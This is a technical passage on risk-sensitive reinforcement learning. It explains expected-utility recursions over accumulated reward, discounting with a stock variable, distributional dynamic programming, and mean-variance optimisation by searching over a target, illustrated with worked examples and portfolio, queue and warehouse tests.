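Let w be the accumulated reward, and treat the pair (s, w) as the state. Set the reward to zero at every step and pay u(w) once, when the run ends. The expected total of these new rewards is E[u(W)]. Now write J(t, s, w) for the highest expected utility that the agent can still reach at time t, in state s, with w already collected. Then

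J(T, s, w) = u(w), and

J(t, s, w) = maxₐ Σ P(r, s′ | s, a) J(t+1, s′, w + r),

where the sum runs over all rewards r and next states s′, and P(r, s′ | s, a) is the probability of getting both after action a. The value of the whole problem is J at time 0 with w = 0, and the maximizing actions form an optimal policy.

In the two-step example, suppose the target return is 1 and the utility is u(W) = −|W − 1|. At the end, a total of 1 is worth 0, and a total of 0 or 2 is worth −1. One step earlier, an agent that has accumulated w = 0 does best to take 1, and an agent that has accumulated w = 1 does best to take 0. Both reach a utility of 0, so playing is worth 0. Stopping is worth −1, so the recursion produces the "offset" plan. A memoryless agent that plays misses the total of 1 in half of all runs, however it picks its second reward, so its expected utility is −0.5.

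The agent chooses "offset" here only because u decreases above 1. If u never decreases, "always 1" is at least as good, because its return is at least as high after either first reward.

### Utilities that need no memory

For two kinds of utility the agent can leave w out. One is the expected return itself. The other is exponential utility, because e^(−β(w + x)) = e^(−βw) e^(−βx): the past multiplies the value of every available action by the same positive factor and so cannot change which is best. For entropic risk, the recursion on the original states is

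V(t, s) = maxₐ −(1/β) ln Σ P(r, s′ | s, a) e^(−β(r + V(t+1, s′))), with V(T, s) = 0.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that, with a finite horizon and no discounting, dynamic programming on the original states can exactly optimize only the expected return and the exponential utilities. Storing the whole distribution of the future return for each state does not add any other objectives. For a fixed policy, however, the same kind of recursion gives every moment of the return, and hence the variance, as Sobel's formula does for discounted returns.

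Entropic risk is a tempting substitute for mean-variance because it needs no extra variable. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, note that for small β it is approximately

E[W] − (β/2) Var(W),

and that it is mathematically more tractable than the variance. In the two-step example with β = 0.5, "always 1" has an entropic value of 1.4381, and its mean-variance score with λ = 0.25 is 1.4375. But the approximation breaks down as β grows. With β = 8 and λ = 4, the two numbers are about 1.087 and 0.5. "Offset" is worth 1 under both objectives, so the mean-variance agent switches to it and the entropic agent does not. No value of β would make the entropic agent switch, because its utility always rises with the return.

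### Discounted returns

With a discount factor γ, a reward r received t steps after the start adds γᵗr to the return, so the agent cannot tell from the accumulated reward w alone how much a further reward will count. The direct fix is to track the current discount z too. After each reward, w becomes w + zr and z becomes γz. *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) uses this method, with costs in place of rewards, and applies the utility to the final total.

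The alternative is a single variable that the agent rescales at every step. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call it the *stock*, and credit Bäuerle and Ott with introducing it in 2011 for CVaR. From a starting value c₀, the stock changes by the rule

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁)/γ.

If Gₜ is the discounted return from time t onwards, this rule gives

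c₀ + G₀ = γᵗ(cₜ + Gₜ).

So at every moment, the stock plus the future return equals the final result in the units of that moment. An agent that wants a return of g starts with a stock of −g and tries to make the sum zero.

Suppose γ = 0.5 and the agent's target is a discounted return of 0.25 from a reward of 2 that it can collect once, at any step. The stock starts at −0.25 and doubles with each step of waiting, to −0.5, −1 and −2. The agent collects when the stock reaches −2, so it doesn't need to count steps. This happens after three steps, when the reward's discounted value is 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25.

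This convenience restricts the utility. The agent compares its options in current units, so dividing everything by γ must not change their order. For a utility f of the stock plus the future return, Ávila Pires and colleagues show that this requires

f(γx) = αf(x) + (1 − α)f(0)

for all x, with some α between 0 and 1. The distance −|x| passes with α = γ, and the squared distance −x² passes with α = γ². An exponential utility fails, and an agent that has one should carry z instead.

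An infinite run has no last step at which to give the utility as a reward, so the designer has to spread it over the run. Ávila Pires and colleagues use the reward αf(cₜ₊₁) − f(cₜ) + (1 − α)f(0), discounted by α. For f(x) = −|x|, it simplifies to |c| − |c + r|, which is how much closer the latest reward brings the agent to its goal. In the example, collecting the 2 at once would give 0.25 − 1.75 = −1.5, whereas collecting it when the stock is −2 gives 2. They also prove the converse for this setting, that if an objective is not an expected utility, or if rescaling by γ can change its ranking, no reward on states with stock is equivalent to it.

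### Memory and coin tosses compared

The recursion is not available for mean-variance, but an agent that can randomise still needs no memory beyond the accumulated reward. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that randomised policies that use the accumulated reward achieve exactly the same pairs of mean and variance as randomised policies that use the full history.

Any policy that uses the full history can be replaced by one that uses only the time t, the state s and the accumulated reward w, without changing the return distribution. At each (t, s, w), the new policy chooses each action with the same probability as the old policy does, averaged over all runs that arrive there. Rewards and transitions depend only on the state, the action and the time, so if both policies reach every pair (s, w) equally often at time t, they also do at time t + 1. By induction this holds up to the end of the run, where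 w is the return. The two policies therefore have the same return distribution, and the same value under any objective that depends only on this distribution. Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022), in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, use a similar replacement for runs that end only when the agent reaches a goal.

Without randomisation, a policy that uses the full history can do strictly better than one whose only record of the past is the accumulated reward. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show this with a three-step process. The first step leads by chance to one of two states, and both then lead to the same third state. There the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble with mean 1 and variance 1. No reward arrives before this choice, so the accumulated reward is always 0 and gives no information about which of the two states the agent visited. The variance of the return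 must be at most 1/2.

If the agent gambles in a fraction q of runs, its mean return is q and its variance is 2q − q², which stays within the bound when q is at most about 0.293. An agent that knows only its state and accumulated reward, and cannot randomize, must gamble always or never. Always gambling would exceed the bound, so it never gambles. An agent that also remembers the first step can choose to gamble after just one of the two chance outcomes. If that outcome has probability 0.2, the agent's mean return is 0.2. The table gives the best mean for each kind of policy in this process and in the two-step example with zero variance.

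| What the action may depend on, besides the time | Two-step example, variance 0 | Three-step process, variance at most 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| State | 0 | 0 |
| State and a coin | 0 | 0.293 |
| State and accumulated reward | 1 | 0 |
| State, accumulated reward and a coin | 1 | 0.293 |
| Full history | 1 | 0.2 |
| Full history and a coin | 1 | 0.293 |

Remembered events are a poor substitute for a coin because the agent cannot choose their probabilities. If both outcomes of the first step had probability 0.5, gambling after one of them would give a variance of 0.75. The agent without a coin could then achieve a mean of only 0, even with full memory.

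### Why a coin helps with a bound and not with a penalty

The one-step version of this problem, which has only the final choice and the same variance bound of 1/2, shows why randomisation helps in the constrained form. The gamble breaks the bound and the safe option earns nothing, so a deterministic policy can only achieve a mean of 0. Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that a policy that gambles with probability q has a variance of at most 2q, so any q up to 1/4 is guaranteed to satisfy the bound.

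A variance penalty sets no limit for the agent to stay just within. A mixture's variance is at least the weighted average of its parts' variances, so the penalised score is convex in the return distribution. A mixture therefore never scores above the weighted average of its parts, and so never above the better part.

This also explains why the best policy can be deterministic and need no history beyond the accumulated reward. Suppose an agent following a randomised policy that uses the accumulated reward tosses all its coins before the run, one for each combination of time, state and accumulated reward. No combination occurs twice in a run, so tossing early does not change how the policy behaves. Once the coins are tossed, the agent follows a deterministic policy. The original policy is therefore a mixture of deterministic policies, at least one of which scores as high as the mixture. Randomised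 policies that use the accumulated reward already do as well as those that use the full history, so a deterministic policy of this kind can do as well as any policy. Xia and Yu reached the same conclusion by a different argument.

Plotting each policy by its mean and variance also shows the difference. Mixtures of two policies with different means lie on a parabola that bulges towards higher variance. Lines of equal penalised score are straight, so the best line touches the parabola at one of its ends. A variance bound is a horizontal line, which can cross the parabola anywhere. In an example by Piribauer and colleagues, the agent makes one choice among four actions. An action with mean 0 and variance 0 is best when λ is at least 3, and the action with the highest mean is best when λ is at most 1/13. For λ between those values, the best action has mean 10/3 and variance 10/9. The fourth action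 is never optimal, and neither is a mixture of actions with different means.

Randomisation can help in the constrained problems, except when the variance bound is exactly zero. A mixture of policies has zero variance only if every policy in it does. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that if any policy has zero variance, so does some deterministic policy that uses the accumulated reward.

For the penalised form, Piribauer and colleagues show that when rewards are non-negative and runs have no time limit, some optimal policy tracks the accumulated reward only up to a bound that one can compute in advance. Past the bound, the agent switches to a fixed memoryless policy that minimizes the expected further reward and, among the policies that do so, the variance, because at such a high total any further reward adds more to the penalty than to the mean.

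### What dynamic programming can optimize when it stores distributions

The recursion above stores one number for each pair (s, w), whereas Ávila Pires and colleagues store the whole distribution of the future return. Working backwards, their method picks at each step the action whose resulting distribution, shifted by the stock, scores highest on the chosen objective. They also show which objectives this *distributional dynamic programming* can optimize.

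The central condition is *indifference to mixtures*. If one way of continuing is at least as good as another from every state and stock, it must still be at least as good when the state and stock are random. With a finite horizon and no discounting, this condition is necessary and sufficient. With discounting, rescaling by γ must also leave the ranking unchanged. If an objective lacks either property, there is some process in which the method can pick a bad action even when it starts from the optimal return distributions.

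Mean-variance lacks the first. In the example for the independence axiom, with λ = 1, a certain 0.1 beats an even gamble on 0 or 2 but loses to it once each is mixed evenly with a certain 2. Suppose the process itself pays 2 in half of all runs and offers this choice in the rest. Working backwards then selects the certain 0.1, although the plan to gamble scores higher from the start. The method uses the full distribution of reward after the choice, but it leaves out the runs that paid 2 instead of offering the choice.

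CVaR fails in the same way. In an example by Ávila Pires and colleagues with α = 0.5, a guaranteed 0 ranks above an even gamble on −1 or 2, because the worst half of outcomes averages 0 for the first and −1 for the second. When each is mixed evenly with a guaranteed 2, those averages become 0 and 0.5, and the order reverses. The researchers still find a CVaR-optimal policy by optimizing an expected utility and choosing the starting stock separately.

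Indifference to mixtures is weaker than the independence axiom because it lets a strict preference become a tie after mixing. A few objectives therefore satisfy it without being expected utilities. One scores a policy 1 if its return is certain to be nonnegative, and 0 otherwise. Any mixture of a safe policy and an unsafe one scores 0, so it ties with the unsafe policy, which no expected utility allows. Distributional dynamic programming can still optimize this objective when the horizon is finite and there is no discounting.

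When the run never ends, the guarantees also require the objective to be *Lipschitz*, which limits how much the score can change when the distribution shifts slightly. Ávila Pires and colleagues give the following guarantees for expected utilities:

| Objective | Finite horizon | Infinite horizon with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected return | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest expected distance from a target | Yes | Yes |
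| Smallest expected shortfall below a target | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest expected squared distance from a target | Yes | No guarantee |
| Highest probability of exceeding a target | Yes | Can fail |

The failure in the last row is endless postponement. An agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait, and wants the highest probability of a positive return. Waiting once doesn't lower that probability, because taking the reward later still makes a positive return certain. The method may therefore recommend waiting at every step, in which case the agent never gets the reward. The paper reports no such failure for the squared distance, only that the calculated values may not converge at the same rate everywhere.

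An objective that is both Lipschitz and indifferent to mixtures must be an expected utility. Ávila Pires and colleagues therefore have no example of another objective that their method can optimize over an infinite discounted run. They leave open whether one exists, because they do not know whether the Lipschitz condition is necessary. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) extends the stock-based framework to more general forms of discounting.

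The theorem also rules out matching a whole target distribution when the mismatch is measured by Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the target is an even chance of 0 or 1, a guaranteed 0 and a guaranteed 1 are equally far from it, but their even mixture matches it exactly. *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (2026) approaches this kind of problem differently, by adjusting the policy directly to steer the accumulated reward towards a prescribed distribution.

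### Experiments in gridworlds and Pong

Ávila Pires and colleagues also built DηN, an agent that learns from experience, to test the approach. It extends QR-DQN, an algorithm in which a neural network estimates quantiles of the return for each action. DηN gives the network the stock as an extra input and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

The simpler tests use four-by-four grids. In the first, one cell gives a reward of 2 and another gives −1, and the agent has to get its discounted return as close as possible to a requested number. The researchers trained the agent 30 times with random starting stocks and γ = 0.997, then ran each trained agent for 200 episodes per request. For eight requests between −8 and 7, the average error was at most 0.15. Some of that error may come from requests that no sequence of moves can meet exactly. When the researchers requested returns that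 the agent had just produced, it came within about 0.03 every time. In a second grid, with one rewarding cell and γ = 0.5, the agent learned to wait before collecting the reward, and met requests from 1 down to 0.06 with no error to two decimals.

Another grid offers a safe reward of 1, or a reward of 3 that the agent can reach only through a cell that gives −2 half of the time. The second route is better on average but worse when the penalty occurs. A single agent trained to maximize CVaR took the safe reward when α was small and the risky route more often as α grew. But it sometimes ended with 0, a poor result at any α. Errors in its estimates could make every action look certain to avoid a shortfall, so the agent rated all actions equally and moved at random. Meanwhile, dividing by γ made the negative stock ever more negative, until no future reward could make up for it.

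Accuracy was also a problem when the agent had to finish quickly while collecting a minimum amount. For a minimum of 1, an optimal agent needs at most 8 steps, but DηN took 11.6 on average. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspected that the heavy penalty of 50 per unit of shortfall magnified small errors in the estimated returns. When they raised the penalty to 500, which should hardly affect an optimal agent, DηN became even more cautious.

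For a harder test, they used the video game Pong, where the agent had to reach a requested discounted score instead of winning by as much as possible. They switched off the benchmark's usual random repetition of actions to make returns deterministic. They also cut episodes from thirty minutes to 25 seconds, because with γ = 0.997 and 15 actions per second, a point is discounted to 0.32 after 25 seconds and to 0.07 after a minute. For six requested scores from −4 to 2, the average error over 12 training runs was between 0.14 and 0.29. For a requested score of 4, the agent reached only 2.26.

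Ávila Pires and colleagues could not reproduce these results without a technique they call *stock editing*. The stock does not affect the game, so they could replace the stock in recorded play with other values and train on the altered records as if they were new experience. They conjecture that the agent failed at 4 because even the edited data contained too little play useful for high scores.

DηN is presented as a proof of concept and handles only expected utilities. It relies on each state having an optimal action, but for other objectives the only optimal policies may be randomised.

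## Solving mean-variance problems by searching over a target

The mean-variance score is the highest of a family of expected utilities, one for each value of a number y, although it is not itself an expected utility. An agent can therefore optimize it by solving problems of the kind in the previous section while searching for the right y.

### From a variance to a target

For any number y,

E[(W − y)²] = Var(W) + (E[W] − y)².

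To check this, write W − y as (W − E[W]) + (E[W] − y) and square it. The cross term averages to zero because W − E[W] does. The last term is zero when y = E[W] and positive otherwise, so

Var(W) = min over y of E[(W − y)²].

In the penalised form the variance carries a minus sign, which turns the minimum into a maximum:

E[W] − λ Var(W) = max over y of E[W − λ(W − y)²].

The number y is the *target*, which Xia and Yu call the pseudo mean. Write S(π) for the mean-variance score of a policy π, m for its mean return, and F(π, y) for its expected value of W − λ(W − y)². Then

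S(π) = F(π, y) + λ(m − y)².

For a fixed y, F is the expected value of a fixed function of the return W, so the agent can maximize F by working backward over states that include the accumulated reward. That fixed function rises until W reaches y + 1/(2λ) and then falls, so an agent that has already collected enough may turn down further rewards.

The best mean-variance score is the maximum of F over both policies and targets, and we can maximize over them in either order. Xia and Yu therefore split the task into an inner problem, which finds the best policy for a given target, and an outer problem, which finds the best target.

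### Why the right target is enough

Suppose π* is a mean-variance optimal policy with mean return y*. Let π be any policy that maximizes F when the target is y*. Then

S(π) ≥ F(π, y*) ≥ F(π*, y*) = S(π*).

The first inequality holds because F never exceeds S, and the second because π maximizes F at this target. The equality holds because y* is the mean of π*. No policy scores higher than π*, so S(π) equals S(π*), and π is mean-variance optimal too. The first inequality is then also an equality, so π has mean y* and therefore the same variance as π*.

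Once the agent knows the mean of one optimal policy, every solution of the fixed-target problem also solves the mean-variance problem, so the agent can use any of them.

The converse fails when optimal policies have different means. In the earlier example with λ = 1, a safe 0 and an even gamble on 0 or 2 both have a mean-variance score of 0. With y = 0, the safe option is worth 0 and the gamble −1, and with y = 1 these values swap, so each target yields only one of the two optimal policies.

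### Why the impossibility result still holds

A designer who knows y* can write a reward whose optimal policies are all mean-variance optimal. That reward still does not express the objective, because it ranks the other policies differently. The table shows this for the two-step example with λ = 8.

| Plan | Mean | Variance | Mean-variance score | Value with y = 0 | Value with y = 1 | Value with y = 1.5 |
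|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −18 |
| Always 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −9.5 |
| Always 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −18.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Offset | 1 | 0 | 1 | −7 | 1 | −1 |
| Amplify | 1 | 1 | −7 | −15 | −7 | −9 |

"Offset" is optimal and has mean 1, so the right target is 1. With that target, "offset" still ranks first, but "stop" falls from second place to last. The return of "stop" never varies, but it is always 1 away from the target, and the rewritten problem penalizes that distance as if it were variance. A policy gets its true mean-variance score only if its mean equals the target, and otherwise it gets a lower one.

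The reward also depends on the process. Suppose every run begins with a bonus of 10, whatever the agent does. All mean-variance scores rise by 10 and their order stays the same, but the right target is now 11. An agent that kept the old target of 1 would choose "stop", to hold its return down to 10. A designer therefore can't choose one reward in advance and use it for agents in different environments.

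### Variance bounds

The same identity helps with the constrained form, because a policy has variance at most v exactly when E[(W − y)²] ≤ v for some y. As shown earlier, no single expected cost can replace a variance bound, but for each fixed y this condition bounds an expected cost. An agent that tracks its accumulated reward and may randomize can solve that fixed-y problem by linear programming. It must then search over y as before.

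In the two-step example with a variance bound of 0.1, the best mean is about 1.113, and the corresponding target is the same. The agent reaches this mean by following "offset" but letting the return end at 2 in about 11.3% of all runs.

### The shape of the outer problem

For one policy, F is a parabola in y:

F(π, y) = −λy² + 2λmy + E[W − λW²].

Every policy's parabola has the same −λy² term, so the parabolas have the same shape, and any two with different means cross exactly once. The outer function g(y) is the highest of these parabolas at each y. There are finitely many deterministic policies, and Xia and Yu prove that the range of targets splits into finitely many intervals, each with one policy that is optimal throughout. They call the points where the optimal policy changes *break points*. Between break points, g is a piece of a concave parabola, but the pieces meet in downward-pointing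 kinks, so g can have several peaks.

In the two-step example with λ = 8, "stop" is optimal for targets y below 0.4375, "offset" is optimal from there to 1.4375, and "always 1" is optimal above that. The function g has three peaks, at y = 0, 1 and 1.5, with heights 0, 1 and −0.5. Between them, it falls to about −1.53 at y = 0.4375 and about −0.53 at y = 1.4375.

The optimal policy's mean never falls as the target y rises, because each unit increase in y changes the difference between two policies' parabolas by 2λ times the difference in their means. In the example, the mean goes from 0 to 1 to 1.5.

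### Alternating between policy and target

Xia and Yu regard solving the inner problem for every possible y as computationally intractable, and propose an algorithm that alternates between the two problems:

1. Start with any deterministic policy.
2. Compute its mean return and make that the target.
3. Solve the inner problem for this target. Keep the current policy if it is among the optimal ones, and otherwise switch to an optimal one.
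4. Repeat from step 2 until the policy stops changing.

No round can lower the mean-variance score. Let π be the current policy with mean m, and π′ the next one with mean m′. Then

S(π) = F(π, m) ≤ F(π′, m) ≤ F(π′, m′) = S(π′).

Whenever the policy changes, the first inequality is strict, so no policy comes up twice and the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds.

The search may stop at a break point, where a second policy with a different mean m″ ties with the current one in F but has a true score higher by λ(m″ − y)². Xia and Yu therefore add a final check that switches to the second policy and continues the search.

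In the two-step example, starting from "always 0" gives a target of 0.5. The table shows that "offset" is the best policy for that target, with a value of −1, so the target moves to 1 and the algorithm stops at the global optimum. "Amplify" has mean 1, so the target starts at 1 and the algorithm goes straight to "offset". However, "stop" (target 0) and "always 1" (target 1.5) are each the best policy for their own target, so the algorithm stays at either one if it starts there.

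| Resting point | Target | Mean-variance score |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Offset | 1 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The alternation gets stuck at "Always 1" because that policy's returns of 1 and 2 are equally far from their average of 1.5. With the target at 1.5, an agent that has collected 1 gets the same penalty whether it takes the second 1 or turns it down, so it takes it. Turning it down would be better only if the target were lowered at the same time, but the alternation never changes the policy and the target together.

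This reasoning doesn't depend on λ, so "always 1" is a resting point for every positive λ. Its score falls without limit as λ grows, while "offset" always scores 1. A designer who starts the algorithm from the policy with the highest expected return, which seems a natural choice, gets no improvement, however large λ is.

Starting from extreme targets doesn't help here either. Because the optimal mean never falls as the target rises, successive targets always move in one direction. The algorithm therefore descends from the top of the range to the highest resting point ("always 1" in the example) and climbs from the bottom to the lowest ("stop"). Only a starting target between 0.4375 and 1.4375 leads to "offset".

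### What local optimality means

Xia and Yu prove that the policy where the algorithm stops is a local optimum in two senses. The function g has a local maximum at the policy's mean, and following any other deterministic policy with a small probability lowers the score, unless that other policy has the same mean and variance.

If an agent at a resting point π with mean m switches to π′ with probability δ, its score becomes

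S(π) + δ[F(π′, m) − F(π, m)] + λδ²(m′ − m)².

The bracket cannot be positive, because π is optimal for the target m. For small δ it outweighs the last term, which contains δ². For "always 1" and "offset" with λ = 8, the formula gives −0.5 − 0.5δ + 2δ². Following "offset" in a tenth of runs lowers the score from −0.5 to −0.53. The score returns to −0.5 at a quarter of runs and is higher beyond that. Any method that improves a policy by small steps will therefore also stay at "always 1".

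### When the alternation finds the global optimum

Xia and Yu give conditions under which every local maximum of g is a global maximum. States and actions must be real numbers or real vectors drawn from convex sets, and the action set must be closed and bounded. The next state and the reward must both be linear in the current state and action, though the coefficients may be random.

The proof works backward from the last step. The final penalty, −λ times the squared distance from the target, is concave. Substituting linear functions into a concave function and averaging over chance events both preserve concavity, as does maximizing over the action when the allowed actions form a convex set. Each earlier value function is therefore concave in the state and the remaining distance to the target, and at the first step this means g is concave. Under the same condition, Xia and Yu show that the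 best target is a linear function of the initial state, so solving the problem from two initial states gives the target for all others.

To see why continuous actions matter, suppose the agent in the two-step example has to play, but can take any amount between 0 and 1 as its second reward. With λ = 8 and a target of 1.5, its utility peaks at a return of 1.5625. After a first reward of 1 it now takes only 0.5625, which lowers its mean to about 1.281. The next target is lower, so the agent takes less again, and the distance to the final target of 1.0625 halves in each round. At that target, the agent's return is 1 or 1.125 and its score is about 1.031, slightly better than "offset". In the original example, the search got stuck at "always 1" only because the agent had to take all of the second reward or none of it.

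### Global search with a grid

Without that condition, a designer can still find a policy arbitrarily close to optimal by trying evenly spaced targets. If the spacing is h, some target lies within h/2 of the optimal policy's mean. The optimal policy loses at most λh²/4 at that target, so the policy found there has a mean-variance score within λh²/4 of the optimum. Xia and Yu use a grid to check their algorithm.

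Each solved target y also rules out policies. Any policy with mean m scores at most g(y) + λ(m − y)², so if g(y) is low, no policy with a mean near y can score well. In the two-step example with λ = 8, the targets 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 give g(y) values of 0, −1, 1, −0.5 and −2.5. "Offset" scores 1. By these bounds, any better policy must have a mean between 1 and about 1.07, and it can score at most about 1.04.

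Xia and Ma (2023), in *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, apply elimination to the related problem of optimizing the steady-state mean and variance of the reward in a process that runs forever. They solve the problem for one target after another, each time removing policies that cannot be optimal, until they reach the global optimum. They describe their algorithm as the first to find the global optimum efficiently. An earlier two-level scheme for discounted processes, in *A unified algorithm framework for mean-variance optimization in discounted Markov decision processes* (2022), guarantees only a local optimum.

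Searching over one number is relatively easy, but each inner problem can still be very large because the accumulated reward may take a great many values.

### Portfolios and the embedding method

As Xia and Yu recount, the best-known solution of a multi-period mean-variance problem comes from Li and Ng, who in 2000 used what they called an embedding method to find the optimal way to rebalance a portfolio. The method is closely related to the target. Multiplying out the square gives

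W − λ(W − y)² = (1 + 2λy)W − λW² − λy².

For a fixed y, the last term is constant and does not affect the choice of policy. The remaining terms belong to the family τW − λW², with τ = 1 + 2λy. Li and Ng embedded the mean-variance problem in this family, solved every member by dynamic programming, and then found the τ that matched the resulting mean. Later work extended the method to continuous time, changing market conditions and the risk of bankruptcy. The explicit solutions depend on the portfolio model, but Xia and Yu made the approach work for general Markov decision processes.

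In the portfolio model, an investor divides wealth between a riskless asset and several risky ones in each period and wants a high mean and a low variance of final wealth. The investor can buy or sell short any amount. Wealth already records all past gains, so the state needs no extra variable. For a given target, the amount in risky assets is proportional to

(y + 1/(2λ)) / (riskless growth in later periods) − (current wealth after one period of riskless growth).

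So the investor takes more risk after losses and less after gains. If wealth is so high that the riskless asset alone would take it past y + 1/(2λ), the amount becomes negative and the investor bets against assets with a higher expected return. This corresponds to turning down a reward in the "offset" plan.

Xia and Yu test their algorithm on an example by Li and Ng with four periods and λ = 2. The riskless asset grows by 4% per period, and three risky assets grow by 16.2%, 24.6% and 22.8% on average. With an initial wealth of 1, the algorithm reaches a target of about 10.1 from each of five starting values between 2 and 20, which agrees with Li and Ng's solution. The formula gives an optimal score of about 5.66, although Xia and Yu also report 5.7761.

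The investor's final wealth averages ten times the initial wealth only because the model allows unlimited borrowing. Under the formula, an investor with 1 unit of wealth puts more than 26 units into risky assets in the first period. Unlimited positions also violate the condition that the set of actions be bounded, but the result still holds because the explicit solution shows directly that g is a single concave parabola.

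The formula also implies that the alternation is slow in this example. Each round closes only about 2.7% of the remaining distance to the best target, so an investor who has the explicit solution has no reason to iterate.

### A queue and a warehouse

Xia and Yu's second test concerns a queue. In each of four periods, a manager chooses how much work to process, between 0 and 1 unit. Processing costs 2 per unit, and any work left at the end of a period costs 1 per unit. With probability 0.5, new work of between 0 and 1 unit arrives. The manager wants a low mean and a low variance of the total cost, with λ = 2.

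When the initial workload is between 4 and 6 units, the queue can neither run empty nor reach its capacity of 10 within four periods, so the linear condition holds. A grid search found a single peak in each case, and the algorithm reached it from all the starting targets in a few rounds. For initial workloads of 4, 5 and 6, the best targets correspond to average costs of 16.59, 20.59 and 24.59. Each extra unit of initial workload adds 4, which is the cost of holding that unit for four periods.

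With an initial workload of 4, a manager who ignored variance could get the average cost down to 15.5. The other 1.09 of the average cost comes from reducing the spread. Every departure from the cheapest plan adds to the cost, so the manager reduces the spread by spending more when little work has arrived and the total would otherwise be low.

The third test is a warehouse with room for ten items, run for ten periods. Demand in each period is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10. An item sells for 4 and costs 2 to order, each unsold item costs 1 per period, and each unit of unmet demand costs 3. Orders come in whole numbers, so the condition for a global optimum fails.

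Xia and Yu solved this problem on a grid of targets 0.1 apart. With λ = 2, the policies found this way are within 0.005 of the optimum. The table shows some of their results.

| Initial stock | Mean return | Variance | Mean-variance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.4 | 67.35 | −80.3 |
| 1 | 57.2 | 68.1 | −79.0 |
| 5 | 67.0 | 81.45 | −95.9 |
| 10 | 74.0 | 131.65 | −189.3 |

More initial stock raises the average return, but beyond the first item it lowers the score because the added variance outweighs the gain.

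They then ran the alternation from five starting targets, −500, −50, 0, 60 and 500. With an initial stock of 0 to 4, all five led to the global optimum. With 5 or more, some led to other local optima, but 500 always led to the global one. Because 500 is above every possible return, the algorithm moved down from it to the highest resting point, which happened to be the best one in all eleven cases.

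The local optima in the warehouse scored nearly as well as the global one, and Xia and Yu suggest that a local optimum may be good enough in practice. One warehouse is weak evidence for this. Its returns can take hundreds of values, so the agent can adjust its policy in small steps, whereas in the two-step example it has to give up a whole unit at once and the loss can be arbitrarily large. Trying several starting targets takes little computation, and searching over a grid of targets gives a guarantee.

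### Learning from sampled runs

All these methods assume that the agent knows the probabilities in the process. Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly used *policy gradients* instead. The policy depends on adjustable parameters, and the program estimates from sample runs how small changes to them would affect the objective.

Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, developed such a method for two objectives, the highest mean under a variance bound and the highest Sharpe ratio. After each run, the program computes ω, the direction in parameter space that would most increase the probability of the actions it took. The gradients of the mean and the variance are then

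∇E[W] = E[Wω] and

∇Var(W) = E[W²ω] − 2E[W] E[Wω].

The last product is difficult to estimate. One run gives an unbiased estimate of either factor, but multiplying two estimates from the same run does not give an unbiased estimate of the product. The full estimate would then be W²ω − 2W²ω = −W²ω, and using it to reduce the variance would increase the average squared return. An unbiased estimate needs two independent runs, which is why researchers call this the *double-sampling problem*.

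Tamar and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping running estimates of the mean and variance, which the program updates faster than the policy. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh followed in 2013 with an actor-critic method, in which the program also learns a value function. A third, slower process adjusts λ to meet the variance bound. Liu, Xie and colleagues object in *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization* (2018) that methods with several update speeds are hard to tune, and that their convergence proofs do not show how many runs the methods need.

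Their own method uses the target. For any number z, z² is the maximum over y of 2zy − y². With z equal to E[W] + 1/(2λ), this removes the square of the mean from the objective, much as the target does. The best y in their version is E[W] + 1/(2λ), which is where the fixed-target utility peaks. After each run, the program makes two updates:

- It moves y towards W + 1/(2λ).
- It moves the policy's parameters in the direction (2yW − W²)ω.

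Since 2yW − W² = y² − (W − y)², the second update gives the most weight to runs with a return close to y. Both updates need only one run. Liu and colleagues prove convergence and bound the error after a finite number of runs, but only relative to a local optimum.

Tamar and colleagues give an example that shows how bad a local optimum can be. An agent acts twice, choosing a reward of 1 or −1 each time. Without randomizing, it can get a total of −2, 0 or 2, always with zero variance, so the best policy under a variance penalty is the one that gets 2. Suppose the agent currently gets −2 and starts choosing 1 at the first step with a small probability ε. Its mean rises by 2ε and its variance by about 4ε. If λ is above 0.5, this lowers the score, so a gradient method stays at −2, the worst of the three totals. The alternation with a target also stays there, with y = −2.

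Both gradient methods also use policies that depend only on the current state, so in the two-step example neither can find "offset" unless the designer adds the accumulated reward to the state.

### Later learning methods

*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) groups methods by the kind of variance they use. Tamar and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use the variance of the return. Bisi and colleagues, and Zhang, Liu and Whiteson in a 2021 paper on mean-variance policy iteration, use per-step variance. With per-step variance, fixing the target y gives an ordinary reward of r − λ(r − y)² at every step, so standard learning algorithms can solve the inner problem without tracking the accumulated reward. However, the agent then optimizes a different objective from one based on the variance of the return.

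*Policy Optimization and Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Mean-variance Team Stochastic Games* (2025) still criticizes policy gradients mainly for local optima and the choice of step size. It prefers policy iteration, which usually converges faster, but it optimizes long-run per-step variance because it holds that policy iteration cannot optimize the variance of total rewards. Standard policy iteration on the original states does have this limitation. Xia and Yu's alternation is a form of policy iteration that works for total rewards, at least up to a local optimum, because it adds the accumulated reward to the state and adjusts a target.

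*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) adopts the mean-variance objective for the return, but subtracts an estimate of variability from each action's value at every step instead of using a target. This update has a unique fixed point when γ is below 1, so the program cannot get stuck at a poor resting point in the way described above.

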